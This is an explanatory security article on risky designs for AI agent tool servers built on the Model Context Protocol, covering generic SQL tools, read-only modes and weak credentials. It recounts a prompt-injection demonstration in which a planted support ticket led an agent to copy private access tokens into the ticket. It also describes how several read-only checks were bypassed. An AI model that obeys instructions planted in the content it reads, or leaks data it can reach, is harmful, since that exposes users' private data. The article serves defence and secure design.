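# Anti-patterns in agent tool design and why they are dangerous

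## How agents call tools, and what makes a tool dangerous

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it do more than write text, such as look up an order, edit a file, send an email or delete a database. The model writes a request, and other software carries it out. Each function the model can request is a *tool*, with a name, a description and a list of parameters. The program that offers tools and carries out the requests is a *tool server*.

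An *anti-pattern* is a design for a tool or tool server that saves its builder work but predictably causes harm. One example is a tool that runs any database query, which spares the developer from writing dozens of narrower tools. Another is a server that requires no login. Since 2025, a handful of these designs have repeatedly appeared in public incidents and demonstrations. Tracing a single tool call shows why they are dangerous.

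### One call from start to finish

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI services. Anthropic has listed ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code as MCP adopters, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

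The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of program, called hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat window or a code editor. It creates a client for each tool server, a small connector that connects only to that server. The server may run on the person's computer or on another machine over the internet.

A tool call begins when the client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which formally defines the tool's parameters. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool with one required parameter, a city name or zip code. The host adds the names, descriptions and schemas to the text that the model reads.

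Suppose someone now asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The model reads the question and the tool's description, then writes a short structured message with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The protocol has no rule for choosing this call, so the model decides from context. Only some hosts show the message to the user for approval before the client sends it to the server.

Outside the conversation, the tool server then contacts a weather service, which probably requires a key, just as a database requires a password and a code-hosting site requires a token. The tool server keeps this *stored credential* and sends it with its requests. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server on the user's own machine should take its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that a program receives when it starts. The server never needs to pass the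 key to the model. The weather service receives a valid key but no information about the person who asked.

The answer, "72°F, partly cloudy," comes back as text. The host adds it to the conversation, and the model either replies or calls another tool. Many errors also come back as text, so the model can correct an argument and try again. One question can therefore lead to a long series of calls with no human input in between.

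### What the protocol leaves to the developer

The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The standard specifies the format of messages in great detail but is much looser about who may send them, since authorization is optional.

In standards of this sort, a capitalised MUST marks a requirement and a capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the previous version, gives the words this force only when they are capitalised, but it uses a lower-case "must" when it says that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The current text on tools uses a capitalised SHOULD to recommend that a human always be able to deny a call. The 2025 overview also says that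 MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

Servers must validate all inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. But the developer has to decide which access controls the data needs, and a server with no access controls can still exchange valid messages with its clients.

There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. A message format cannot distinguish a table of recipes from a table of salaries. The designers also wanted the standard to spread, and their first design principle is that "servers should be extremely easy to build". To illustrate the risk of that ease, the NSA describes a developer who sets up a small weather server without restrictions, which somebody later repurposes to handle sensitive data about the people at a location. The agency found that many implementations omit authentication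 entirely, and that those that have it often do not separate permission to read from permission to delete. The security company Akamai credited the July 2026 revision with removing several old weaknesses, including weak authentication methods, but judged that it left the critical security boundaries to developers.

### Authentication, authorization and scope

People often confuse authentication, authorization and scope, but a hotel shows the difference. The receptionist looks at a guest's passport to establish who is asking, which is *authentication*. The hotel then decides that this guest may use room 412 and the pool, which is *authorization*. The doors that the key card opens are its *scope*. The first two terms have had settled meanings since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined "authenticate" as verifying the identity of whoever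 makes a request and "authorize" as granting access to certain information.

Any of the three can fail while the others work. If a hotel checks every passport but gives each guest a master card, its authentication is excellent but its scopes are too broad. If it programs each card for one room and then leaves the cards on the counter, its scopes are careful, but anyone can take a card without being authenticated.

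A tool server has to handle both its callers' credentials and its own correctly. If the developer has switched authorization on, callers present a token with named scopes, such as permission to read files. The server presents its own stored credential to the database or service behind it. MCP's authorization rules cover the caller's token and forbid the server to pass it along, so the credential for the database or service is separate. A caller whose token allows only reading may be talking to a server that holds an administrator's password, in which case only the server's own code limits the caller to reading.

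The scopes that clients request also tend to widen. The standard advises clients to request only the scopes they need, but if a server doesn't indicate which those are, clients are supposed to request every scope it lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that this fallback exists because general-purpose clients usually lack the information to choose among unfamiliar scopes. It also lists publishing every possible scope and using catch-all scopes as common mistakes.

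### The credential sets the worst case

A tool's description is text that helps a model choose which tool to call. The database never receives this description. It checks the credential and carries out any command the credential permits, even one that contradicts the description.

The server's code sits between the two. A tool for looking up orders may contain one fixed query with a blank for the order number, and as long as the code is correct, the tool can do nothing else, even if its credential permits much more. In general, a tool can do only what both its code and its credential allow. A flaw in the code lets the tool do more, up to the limit of what the credential permits. A careful reviewer who wants to know the worst a tool could do therefore starts from the credential.

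The protocol's own documentation has examples of both extremes. Its weather tool accepts a city name, so an agent can do very little with it. Another tool, included to illustrate an unrelated feature, accepts a database query and runs it on Google Cloud Spanner, a commercial database. Because a query can request anything the database offers, the code of a *generic query tool* like this one hardly restricts the agent, and the only real limit is what the tool's credential permits.

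A tool server on a personal computer ordinarily runs with the same privileges as the host application, so even without a password it may be able to reach every file the user can open. Hiding a tool does not reduce its access. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, notes that a server may leave a tool off the list it shows some users but still let them call it.

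The remedy is *least privilege*, a design principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. It says that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. The rule is useful because it does not depend on guessing what will go wrong. For example, a credential that can only read one table limits a thief, a bug and a mistaken model equally.

However, narrow permissions mean more interruptions when a task turns out to need more access. Granting only the permissions a job needs is also harder for an agent than for a payroll program, because the job may not be known in advance. An assistant might plan a trip in the morning and repair a website in the afternoon, so its owner is tempted to grant everything at the start. An individual tool can still have a job narrow enough to write down, which is a strong reason to apply the rule to tools. The generic query tool loses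 this advantage because its job is too broad.

### Borrowed authority

Stored credentials can lead to a fault that Hardy (1988) named the confused deputy. In his example, customers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics on its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write in its home directory, which also held the billing file. When one customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

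Nobody had broken into the system. Hardy insisted that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the compiler got its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to state which one it was using for each file. Such a program is called a *confused deputy*. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority leads the program to use it on their behalf.

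Hardy's colleagues first tried to patch the system with a command for switching between the two authorities, but found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy instead proposed using capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants access to it. Customers could then give the compiler capabilities only for files they were already allowed to write.

A tool server is a deputy because it exists to use its own access at someone else's request. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP does not inherently carry the user's identity from the host to the server, so a server with high privileges may act with no way to identify the user it is acting for. The nearest thing to Hardy's ticket is a credential issued for the person behind the call. That would stop one customer from reading another's records through a shared server, but it would do much less to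 protect a person whose own agent misuses their files.

### Three routes to harm

The simplest way to misuse a tool server is to call it directly. PortSwigger notes that an MCP server on the web accepts requests from any program that can send them, not only from AI assistants. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), a study by a company that maps internet-connected systems, describes exposed servers without a login as open endpoints where outsiders can list and invoke the tools. Training a model to be cautious, or asking the user to approve a model's calls, has no effect on this kind of misuse because no model is involved.

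An attacker can instead work through the model, by placing text where an agent will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. This is called *prompt injection*. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that it works because the model reads the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a fetched web page or email as one long sequence, and cannot reliably tell which of them has the right to give orders. Willison, a software developer, coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into a web form run as a database command. People often confuse prompt injection, where the user is usually the victim, with jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into saying something its maker forbids.

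Vendors sell filters against prompt injection. Willison was "deeply suspicious" of those that advertise catching 95 percent of attacks, a rate that counts as failure in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who can learn from failures should do better than that.

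Willison's more useful contribution is a test that does not depend on detecting planted text. An agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination called the *lethal trifecta*. If any one of the three is missing, planted text cannot get private data to a stranger. But the three easily occur together. An email tool supplies both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can write to the inbox. Almost any tool that makes a web request can send data out. MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and sometimes a single server supplies all three. The test covers only data theft. Planted text can still cause a deletion without a way to send data out if the agent that reads it has a *destructive tool*, one that can delete or overwrite data in a way that is hard to undo.

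The remaining route involves no attacker. A model misreads a request, mistakes a live system for a test copy, or responds to an error by trying something more drastic. The protocol returns errors as text so that the model can adjust and retry. This helps when the error is a badly formatted date, but less so when the error comes from a check that protects the data. Neither a login nor a filter for planted text prevents such mistakes, because the caller is legitimate and no text was planted.

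### The designs, and where OWASP puts them

Six designs recur in the public cases. OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software security risks, has drafted a top ten for MCP, and the table matches each design to the closest entries. The matching involves some judgement because OWASP sorts by risk rather than by design.

| Anti-pattern | Why builders choose it | Nearest entries in the OWASP MCP Top 10 |
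|---|---|---|
| A tool that runs any database query | One tool does the work of many | MCP05, Command Injection & Execution; MCP02, Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep |
| A read-only mode that callers can escape | A setting is quicker than a new database account | MCP05; MCP02 |
| A server or gateway without a login | It works at once | MCP07, Insufficient Authentication & Authorization; MCP09, Shadow MCP Servers |
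| Responses that return too much | Passing on the whole record takes no thought | MCP10, Context Injection & Over-Sharing; MCP01, Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure |
| A credential of unclear scope | One token serves every task | MCP02; MCP01 |
| Deletion without confirmation | Nothing interrupts the agent | MCP02, in part |

A *gateway*, in the third row, is a server that forwards requests to other tools or services. "Shadow" servers are those that staff set up without their organisation's approval, often with default passwords. Prompt injection (MCP06) and missing logs (MCP08) have their own entries. OWASP covers deliberately malicious servers separately, mainly under tool poisoning (MCP03) and supply chain attacks (MCP04).

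The list is not final. Its entries are labeled 2025, but in late November 2026 the project's roadmap still placed it in beta release and pilot testing, the third of five phases. None of the ten entries describes a model that destroys data by mistake. The entry on scope creep comes closest to covering deletion without confirmation, because it concerns agents with excessive capabilities, but it describes an attacker exploiting them.

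## A tool that runs any SQL: the Supabase demonstration of 2025

SQL is the language programs use to read, add, change or delete data in most business databases. A single line of SQL can look up one price, double every price in a shop or delete the whole price list.

Supabase, a company that hosts databases for app developers, released a tool server in April 2025. It includes a generic query tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes. In July 2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how a stranger could use this tool to get private data by writing to customer support.

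### The demonstration

In the demonstration, a company keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database, and a developer asks Cursor's agent, which works inside an AI code editor, to list the latest ones. An attacker has filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent. The agent reads the ticket, follows the instructions, looks up a private table of access tokens and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

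Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis on why the database allowed this. Supabase runs PostgreSQL, a database with *row-level security*, which is a set of rules that decide which rows each role (an account with its own permissions) may see or change. A typical rule lets customers see only their own tickets. But Cursor had access through a role called service_role, which is exempt from all such rules.

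So the database received valid commands from an account authorized to give them. The agent was a confused deputy because it used its own access to the tokens on behalf of the ticket's author, who had no right to them. A single tool server also supplied all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, as GitHub's server had in an earlier demonstration. The tickets were the untrusted content, the tokens were the private data, and the agent's permission to write in the ticket provided a way to get the data out.

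General Analysis built the scenario as a demonstration, and there is no known victim. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase's reply that September, stated that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a leak would consist of ordinary queries from a legitimate account, and a victim might never notice it.

### Why a generic query tool amounts to administrator access

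The only real limit on a generic query tool is its credential. If the credential belongs to an administrator, anyone who controls the tool's input has an administrator's access to the database.

In a tool that looks up an order, the developer has already chosen the table, the action and the fields to return, and the caller supplies only an order number. With raw SQL, the caller chooses the table, the action and the fields, and the developer chooses only the credential.

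This leaves the server with very little to check. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs. For an order lookup this is easy, because the server only has to check that the input is a number and that the order exists and belongs to the person asking. The input to a generic query tool is a small program. The server can confirm that it is valid SQL, but it can't determine whether the query serves the developer's purpose, because it has no record of that purpose. A developer repairing a broken integration might have a good reason to read the token table, and could use the same query as an attacker.

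Some servers try to make up for this by searching the query's text for forbidden commands, a method with a poor record. Even a perfect filter could block only commands that are dangerous in general. It would allow a query that reads a table, which is usually harmless but was half of the theft in the demonstration.

However, the equivalence depends on the credential. A generic query tool that can reach only a table of product descriptions is nearly harmless. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a raw SQL tool that runs with the privileges of the logged-in database user, so its access could range from narrow to broad depending on who uses it.

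When a developer gives an agent their own administrator access, everyone who can put text in front of the agent gets a chance to use that access. A developer who reads a strange request in a support ticket will probably ignore it, but an agent may carry it out.

### An invented shop

An imaginary online shop has 50,000 customers and a database with 40 tables. It wants a chatbot that tells customers where their parcels are.

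The quickest way to build it is to give the chatbot a raw SQL tool with an administrator's credential. The chatbot can then read, add, change or delete rows in each of 40 tables, which makes 160 combinations of table and action. Its job requires only one of them, reading the orders table. The other 159 include reading the staff's salaries and changing the balance on a gift card, and the credential also lets the chatbot delete whole tables.

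A limit on response size can still allow a large data leak. Google Cloud's tool cuts off any response above 10 megabytes. If each customer's name, address, email and telephone number take up 200 bytes, the details of 50,000 customers fit within that limit.

The alternative is an order-status tool. The model supplies one order number, and the tool returns only the order's status, carrier and expected delivery date. The query is fixed except for the order number, which comes from the model, and the customer's identity, which the server takes from the customer's login. If the order doesn't belong to that customer, the query returns nothing.

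| Worst case for one call | Raw SQL tool with an administrator's credential | Order-status tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | Any SQL statement | One order number |
| Tables within reach | 40 | 1 |
| Customers whose data it can return | 50,000 | 1 |
| Fields it can return | All | 3 |
| Data it can change or delete | All | None |

Taking the customer's identity from the login greatly limits what a fooled model can expose. Even a completely fooled model can ask about any order, but the tool will return results only for orders belonging to the customer in the conversation. If the model supplied the identity as well, a dishonest customer could persuade it to name someone else, and could repeat this for everyone in the database. If each customer had placed four orders, that would expose the status of 200,000 orders, though still none of the salaries.

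Large vendors already support this arrangement. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes a feature of Google's open-source database server that automatically fills in a tool's parameter from the user's login token. Oracle's server passes the logged-in user's identity into the database session when a custom SQL tool runs. Oracle uses employees' expense claims as its example.

The order-status tool stays narrow only if its code passes the order number to the database as a value, separate from the text of the query. If the code pastes the number into the text, the tool is open to SQL injection. The shop can limit the damage from such a bug by giving the tool a database role that can read only five columns of the orders table, the three the tool returns and the two it searches by. A bug might then reveal other people's deliveries, but nothing from the other 39 tables.

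### Supabase's reply

Supabase replied about ten weeks after Willison wrote about the demonstration, and accepted that it had to protect people who connect agents to their live databases. The reply's author had at first disputed the setup, since a careful company would not do this. But many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and no security team, and "are developing on production databases".

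Supabase also admitted that its first defences had reduced the risk without removing it, and concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". It had wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with models that try to spot dangerous text.

Supabase's reply on row-level security is harder to accept. Supabase denied that MCP bypasses these rules and said they "remain fully enforced", but added in the next sentence that a server may operate at a higher privilege, "as was this case".

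According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, superusers and roles with a bypass attribute always skip row-level security, and a table's owner normally does too. Supabase's *Postgres Roles* says that the company's interface uses service_role, the role General Analysis described, "to bypass Row Level Security".

Supabase is right in a narrow sense, because MCP did not break anything and PostgreSQL applied its rules as written. But those rules exempt this role, so they did not hide any rows from the agent. "Fully enforced" would mislead a shop owner who had carefully written rules about who may see which row. The claim would hold for a server that connected with the role of an ordinary signed-in user. Supabase has published a separate tool server for that purpose, which connects an app's own users through its ordinary interface.

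Even then, row-level security only controls access to rows, so it doesn't stop a command that empties a whole table at once. Ordinary database permissions have to prevent that. Row-level security also does nothing for a table until somebody switches it on. Once it is on, PostgreSQL shows ordinary roles no rows if the table has no rules yet.

The reply's main advice was "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." For companies that run the whole system, including the model, Supabase also suggested CaMeL, a design in which a privileged model plans the work and controls the tools while a quarantined model handles the untrusted data. In the support example, the quarantined model could summarise the ticket, but the planted text would never reach the model that decides which queries to run. A developer who installs Cursor can't rebuild it this way, so this second suggestion helps platform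 builders more than the solo developers the reply set out to protect.

### What the three settings stop

Supabase's server has three settings that narrow an agent's access: read-only mode, project scoping and feature groups. They address different problems, and only some would have helped in the July demonstration.

Read-only mode runs the agent's SQL under a PostgreSQL role that can't write, and switches off the server's other tools that make changes, such as the one that creates a project. The database enforces the limit on writing, so the limit doesn't depend on how a program interprets the query. With this mode on, the agent in the demonstration could still have read the tokens but not copied them into the ticket. Willison therefore credited the mode with removing one of the three parts of the trifecta.

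Read-only mode prevents the agent from leaking data by writing it to the database, but the agent can still read the database. If it has another tool that can send an email or fetch a web page, it may leak data that way instead. Supabase wrote that prompt injection "remains the number one concern" in this mode. Willison still thought the risk was enormous and urged the company to explain it much more clearly in its documentation.

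Project scoping limits the server to one project, which in Supabase is roughly one app with its database. Without scoping, the server can access every project in the organisation. Scoping also removes the account tools, which list, create and pause projects. It is useful for a developer with a hobby site and a medical app in the same account, because text planted on the hobby site then can't lead the agent to patient data. It would not have helped in the demonstration, where the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

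Feature groups let a developer switch off whole sets of tools, such as those that deploy code. The demonstration needed only the database group, which contains the raw SQL tool, and a developer who wants to ask the agent questions about tickets will leave that group on.

The groups also overlap in a way users might not expect. Supabase has since added notebooks, shared documents that can contain SQL written by anyone with access to the project. Supabase warns in its November 2026 documentation that an agent with the notebooks group can run this SQL even if its owner has disabled the database group. A user who wants to stop an agent from running SQL therefore has to know about both groups.

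### The hosted server in late 2026

When Supabase replied, it did not host the tool server itself. Developers ran it on their own machines or used another company's copy. Seventeen days later, Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version that any agent could reach at a single web address.

The hosted version lets developers log in through a browser. Before, they created an access token by hand and pasted it into a settings file, and they could easily publish it by accident with the rest of their code. At launch, the browser login gave an agent either every permission or none. Supabase now tells people who still create tokens by hand to limit each one to a single project and to the permissions its tools need. Developers who register their own app for the browser login must still grant it write access to everything available.

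The defaults still give the agent broad access. If the user does not select a project, the agent can reach all of them, and read-only mode is off. Every group of tools that the connection supports is on except file storage, so the raw SQL tool is available from the start. Supabase recommends read-only mode and project scoping, but the server's base URL sets neither.

A newer protection applies to destructive SQL. When the server detects a statement that would destroy data, it can pause the call and show the user a confirmation form. Most agent programs separately request approval before any tool call, and Supabase advises people to keep that on too. The company has warned that people grow tired of approving calls and that the important part of a long call may be off screen.

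Supabase describes several gaps in the confirmation. The detection may miss some destructive statements. Some agent programs can answer the form automatically, so an answer does not prove that a person saw it. A user can switch the form off for chosen tools. If the agent's program can't display forms, the SQL runs without this confirmation.

With notebooks, by contrast, if a program can't display the confirmation form, the server refuses to delete a notebook or run any SQL in it that needs confirmation. This is safer because the missing feature inconveniences the user instead of putting data at risk. The notebook form also appears for changes in general, while the raw SQL form appears only for changes the server classes as destructive.

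In the July demonstration, the agent read one table and added a row to another. This destroyed nothing, so the confirmation for destructive SQL would probably not have appeared. That confirmation helps stop an agent from deleting a table by mistake, but it was not designed to prevent theft.

Supabase has softened its advice on real data. In May 2026 it still told users "Don't connect to production" and described the server as a tool for development and testing only. By November it advised users to connect to a production project only when a task requires evidence from it, and then to use read-only mode, project scoping, a reduced set of tools and the narrowest query that will do.

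The new advice is more realistic, because some faults appear only in live data and people were connecting agents to it anyway. But only the old rule left a successful attacker with almost nothing of value, because the customer records were invented. The new advice relies on settings that users have to remember to turn on.

### When open-ended queries are worth having

A generic query tool is useful because developers and analysts often can't predict which queries they will need. A developer tracing a fault may compare failed payments with orders, then look for duplicate accounts because of what the comparison showed. Nobody could write a separate tool for every such query in advance. Someone building a new app also needs to create and change tables.

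In development, a fairly easy solution is to let the agent run any SQL on a copy of the database. If the copy contains invented or disguised data, the worst outcome is the loss of something replaceable. This works only if the agent's credential opens nothing but the copy. Google makes a similar distinction between development and production. According to Glama's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, a directory's copy of Google's description, the toolbox offers ready-made generic tools for use while developers build an app, and a framework for specialised tools for agents in production.

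Live data is harder to handle safely. If an analyst needs open-ended SQL there, the best place to set limits is the database role. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a security bulletin about the company's PostgreSQL tool server, calls a dedicated role with only the necessary privileges "the strongest control", because the database enforces the boundary whatever SQL arrives. AWS advises against connecting as a superuser or as the main administrator. For read-only work, it recommends a role that can read only the parts of the database the agent needs and that forces transactions to be read-only.

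A role of this kind would have prevented the leak in the demonstration, even with raw SQL. An agent that can read the tickets but not the token table can't reveal the tokens, whatever instructions a ticket contains. Somebody has to decide in advance which tables the work requires, and the open-ended tool was attractive because it let them avoid that decision. But choosing tables is much less work than predicting every question.

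### Microsoft's query builder

Microsoft has tried to keep much of the flexibility without letting the model write SQL. Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026) calls the usual practice of having a model turn a plain-language question into SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age". With the company's SQL MCP Server, the model fills in something like a form instead.

Suppose a manager asks which customer brought in the most revenue. The model specifies a set of sales records, chooses "sum" as the calculation and revenue as the field, and adds a filter for active customers. It also groups the totals by customer and sorts them from largest to smallest. Ordinary software turns the form into SQL, and the same form always produces the same query. Microsoft gives complex examples, such as finding the regions whose average revenue exceeded $2 million a quarter.

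According to Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026), the server has seven tools, which describe the available data; create, read, update and delete records; calculate totals; and run stored procedures (routines the developer has saved in the database). None can create or alter a table. The developer lists the tables, views and procedures that the agent may use, and decides which actions and fields each role gets. A small fixed set of tools also keeps the model's working text shorter than a separate tool for every question would, because each tool adds a description.

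Microsoft mainly argues that models are unpredictable, and that subtle errors are most likely in complicated queries, where people most want help. The builder removes one source of error, since its SQL will always match the form, but the model can still fill in the form wrongly. In one of Microsoft's own examples, the question is about the past 12 months, but the filter starts on 1 January 2025, fourteen months before the company published the example. The builder would include that wrong date in the SQL.

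Structured tools don't stop planted text from steering an agent either. If a role can read the tokens and write to the tickets, an agent can copy the tokens into a ticket with a read and a create, without writing any SQL. Microsoft turns on all seven tools by default, including the one that deletes records. The short setup example in its announcement gives anonymous callers every permission on a table of customers, so copying it onto a public server would leave the customers' data unprotected.

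A predefined query is therefore still safer for a job as well defined as the shop chatbot's. Microsoft's server supports this too, since a developer can switch off the built-in tools and offer chosen stored procedures as custom tools. The shop's order-status lookup could be one of them, provided the customer's identity still came from the login. The query builder better suits staff with varied questions about data they are already allowed to see.

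Its most valuable protection may be the developer's list of what the agent can reach, because the developer has to think about the token table before adding it. But Microsoft has made the list optional with a newer feature that inspects the database each time the server starts and builds the configuration automatically. Microsoft offers this feature to companies that are comfortable with "limited abstraction". Developers who use it don't have to write the list, so they don't have to decide whether the agent should be able to reach the tokens.

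## Read-only modes that depend on checking the query text

Developers who want an agent to answer open-ended questions about live data often keep the generic query tool and add a *read-only mode*, a setting meant to stop the tool from changing anything. Supabase's read-only mode relies on a database role that can't write. Many other tool servers connect with whatever role the user supplies, which may well be able to write, and try to let only harmless queries through.

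Enforcing read-only mode by checking the query text spares users from creating a new database account, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around such checks, even in carefully built products.

| Tool server | How it restricted queries | What it missed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reference Postgres server | A temporary read-only state in the database | A query could end that state | In the source code, but never in the package people install |
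| Apache Doris MCP Server | A validator for each query | A parameter sent alongside the query | Version 0.6.1 |
| AWS Labs Postgres server | A list of forbidden SQL | Dangerous SQL that was not on the list | Version 1.1.7 |
| Postgres MCP Pro | A full parser and a list of permitted functions | One position in the query | None by early December 2026 |

### Anthropic's reference server

Alongside MCP, Anthropic published a set of reference servers to show developers how to build their own. The PostgreSQL server had one tool, which ran SQL and was presented as read-only.

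It relied on a *transaction*, a group of statements that a database treats as a unit. A transaction ends with a commit, which keeps its changes, or a rollback, which discards them. If a program opens a transaction as read-only, PostgreSQL blocks any changes to data until the transaction ends. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the server handled each call by opening a read-only transaction, running the model's SQL and rolling the transaction back.

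If the model sent only a command to delete every table, the read-only transaction made PostgreSQL return an error. But the software that connected the server to the database accepted several statements in one request, so the model could send a command that ended the transaction, and any statements after it ran without the restriction. When the server then tried to roll back, there was no transaction left to undo.

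Datadog Security Labs called this a SQL injection. The term fits, even though the tool is designed to run any SQL, because the developers intended the caller's input to be a single query inside a fixed sequence of statements, and a caller could use that input to change the sequence.

Datadog's patch sends the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement. The database rejects any text that contains more, so the patch doesn't need to search for forbidden words.

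The flaw was present in the first release, on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported it eight days later. A Datadog engineer, unaware of that report, reported it again on 1 April 2025 and included a patch. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the server, received the patch on 9 April and released a fixed version the same day. Anthropic repaired its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server that day along with others it considered unready for production.

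The fix never reached npm, the registry from which most people install the server. In August 2025, after the server was archived, Datadog counted 21,000 downloads a week from npm and another 1,000 from Docker Hub, a second registry. By spring 2026 the npm figure had tripled to 63,270 a week, according to *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, a page from Socket, which monitors open-source packages. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, reported 312,391 downloads in a month, up from 100,059 in November 2025.

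These counts include demonstrations and automated test runs, so they don't measure how many people are in danger. Pauly, who sells a competing product, concedes that the server is fine for a small development database. But some teams start with a demonstration and later connect the same server to real data. The archive has a notice that no security fixes will come, but the install command still works and doesn't take users to the archive. The package's description on Socket still read "read-only access to PostgreSQL databases".

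Anthropic could have published the repaired code as a final release, which would have protected most people who installed the server afterwards. Archiving the server mainly warned people who looked at its source code, and it came too late for developers who had already used the server as a model. Node.js Security's *SQL Injection and Bypassing "Read-Only" Mode in Xata's MCP Server* describes the same flaw in nearly identical code from Xata, a database company, which then removed it.

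### Apache Doris: a parameter nobody checked

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data quickly, often for dashboards and reports. Its tool server had far more security than Anthropic's example. According to Akamai, it verified each user's login token, assigned the user one of four clearance levels from public to secret, and ran every query through a validator.

The function that executed queries took five parameters. The validator checked the one that held the query. Another was meant to hold a short name, and the server placed it in front of the query without validating or cleaning it, so a caller could supply SQL instead of a name. The validator also checked only the first part of the query.

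Akamai concluded that an attacker with access to any connected client could run any command on the database. Chen (2026) rated the flaw only moderate in Apache's announcement, *CVE-2025-66335*. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) Requiring a connected client makes an attack harder, but it offers less protection when the client is an agent that reads strangers' text, because instructions planted in that text may be enough to steer it.

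Akamai told Apache about the flaw on 27 November 2025. Apache issued a patch on 30 December and the flaw was publicly announced in April 2026. The patched version also fixed a second flaw, which Apache describes as another way to bypass the validator and reach metadata outside the caller's intended database. If an administrator had turned off authentication, anonymous callers could exploit it too.

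The validator should have examined the final text, after the server had assembled it. Checking only the beginning is a common shortcut, and Akamai found that Apache Pinot's server checked only a query's first word. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, combined a similar shortcut with the mistake in Anthropic's server. NVD's *CVE-2026-48774 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that ProxySQL's read-only tool searched the text for forbidden fragments and checked the first keyword. Sawicki reported in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool then sent the whole text over a connection that accepted several statements, so a harmful statement could follow a harmless one. ProxySQL has since patched the flaw.

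### AWS Labs: a list of forbidden SQL

AWS Labs' open-source tool server for PostgreSQL is read-only by default. It compared each query with a *denylist*, a list of things to refuse.

In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* disclosed that the list was incomplete, so crafted SQL could change data in read-only mode. A separate write-up, also titled *CVE-2026-85787*, gives an example in which the list blocked a command but not a function that does the same job.

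AWS published a second bulletin five days later about a worse consequence of the same weak validator. Some SQL that got past it could run operating-system commands on the database's host machine. This was possible only if an organisation ran PostgreSQL on its own machines and had given the tool's role superuser status or a special privilege for running programs.

Both bulletins describe the attacker as unauthenticated. The attacker plants SQL in content that the server processes when a legitimate user works with it, rather than connecting to the server directly. AWS Labs released the repaired version on 25 June, ten weeks before the first bulletin, so anyone who updated promptly was protected from this attack before AWS explained the reason for the update.

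A denylist allows everything its writer didn't think of. A database language offers many ways to do the same thing, and each new version of the database may add more. Similar problems appeared in two other AWS Labs servers that summer. For the MySQL server, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) traces the flaw to pattern matching that used different rules from MySQL for what separates one word from the next. The DocumentDB server, whose database stores documents rather than tables, takes queries written as a series of processing steps. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) reports that two kinds of step that can write data got past its read-only check, so the problem is not limited to SQL.

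AWS has fixed both. Its *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the MySQL server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the real boundary is the database user's permissions. That description is honest, but someone who turns on a setting called read-only probably expects a stronger guarantee.

### Postgres MCP Pro: a parser with a gap

Crystal DBA's Postgres MCP Pro used a much better method. Its restricted mode passed each query through a parser, a program that represents the grammatical structure of the text as a tree, with a separate place for each table, condition and function.

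A word filter that blocks "drop", which in SQL can delete a table, might also block a search for "drop earrings". A parser can distinguish the command from the search text. Postgres MCP Pro also used an *allowlist*, which lets a query use only the functions on the list. If a new version of PostgreSQL adds a dangerous function, an allowlist blocks it until somebody adds it to the list.

However, SQL allows functions in several positions, and in one of them the server failed to check function names against its allowlist. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, explains that a caller could use this position to run functions that read files on the database server, even though the allowlist excluded them.

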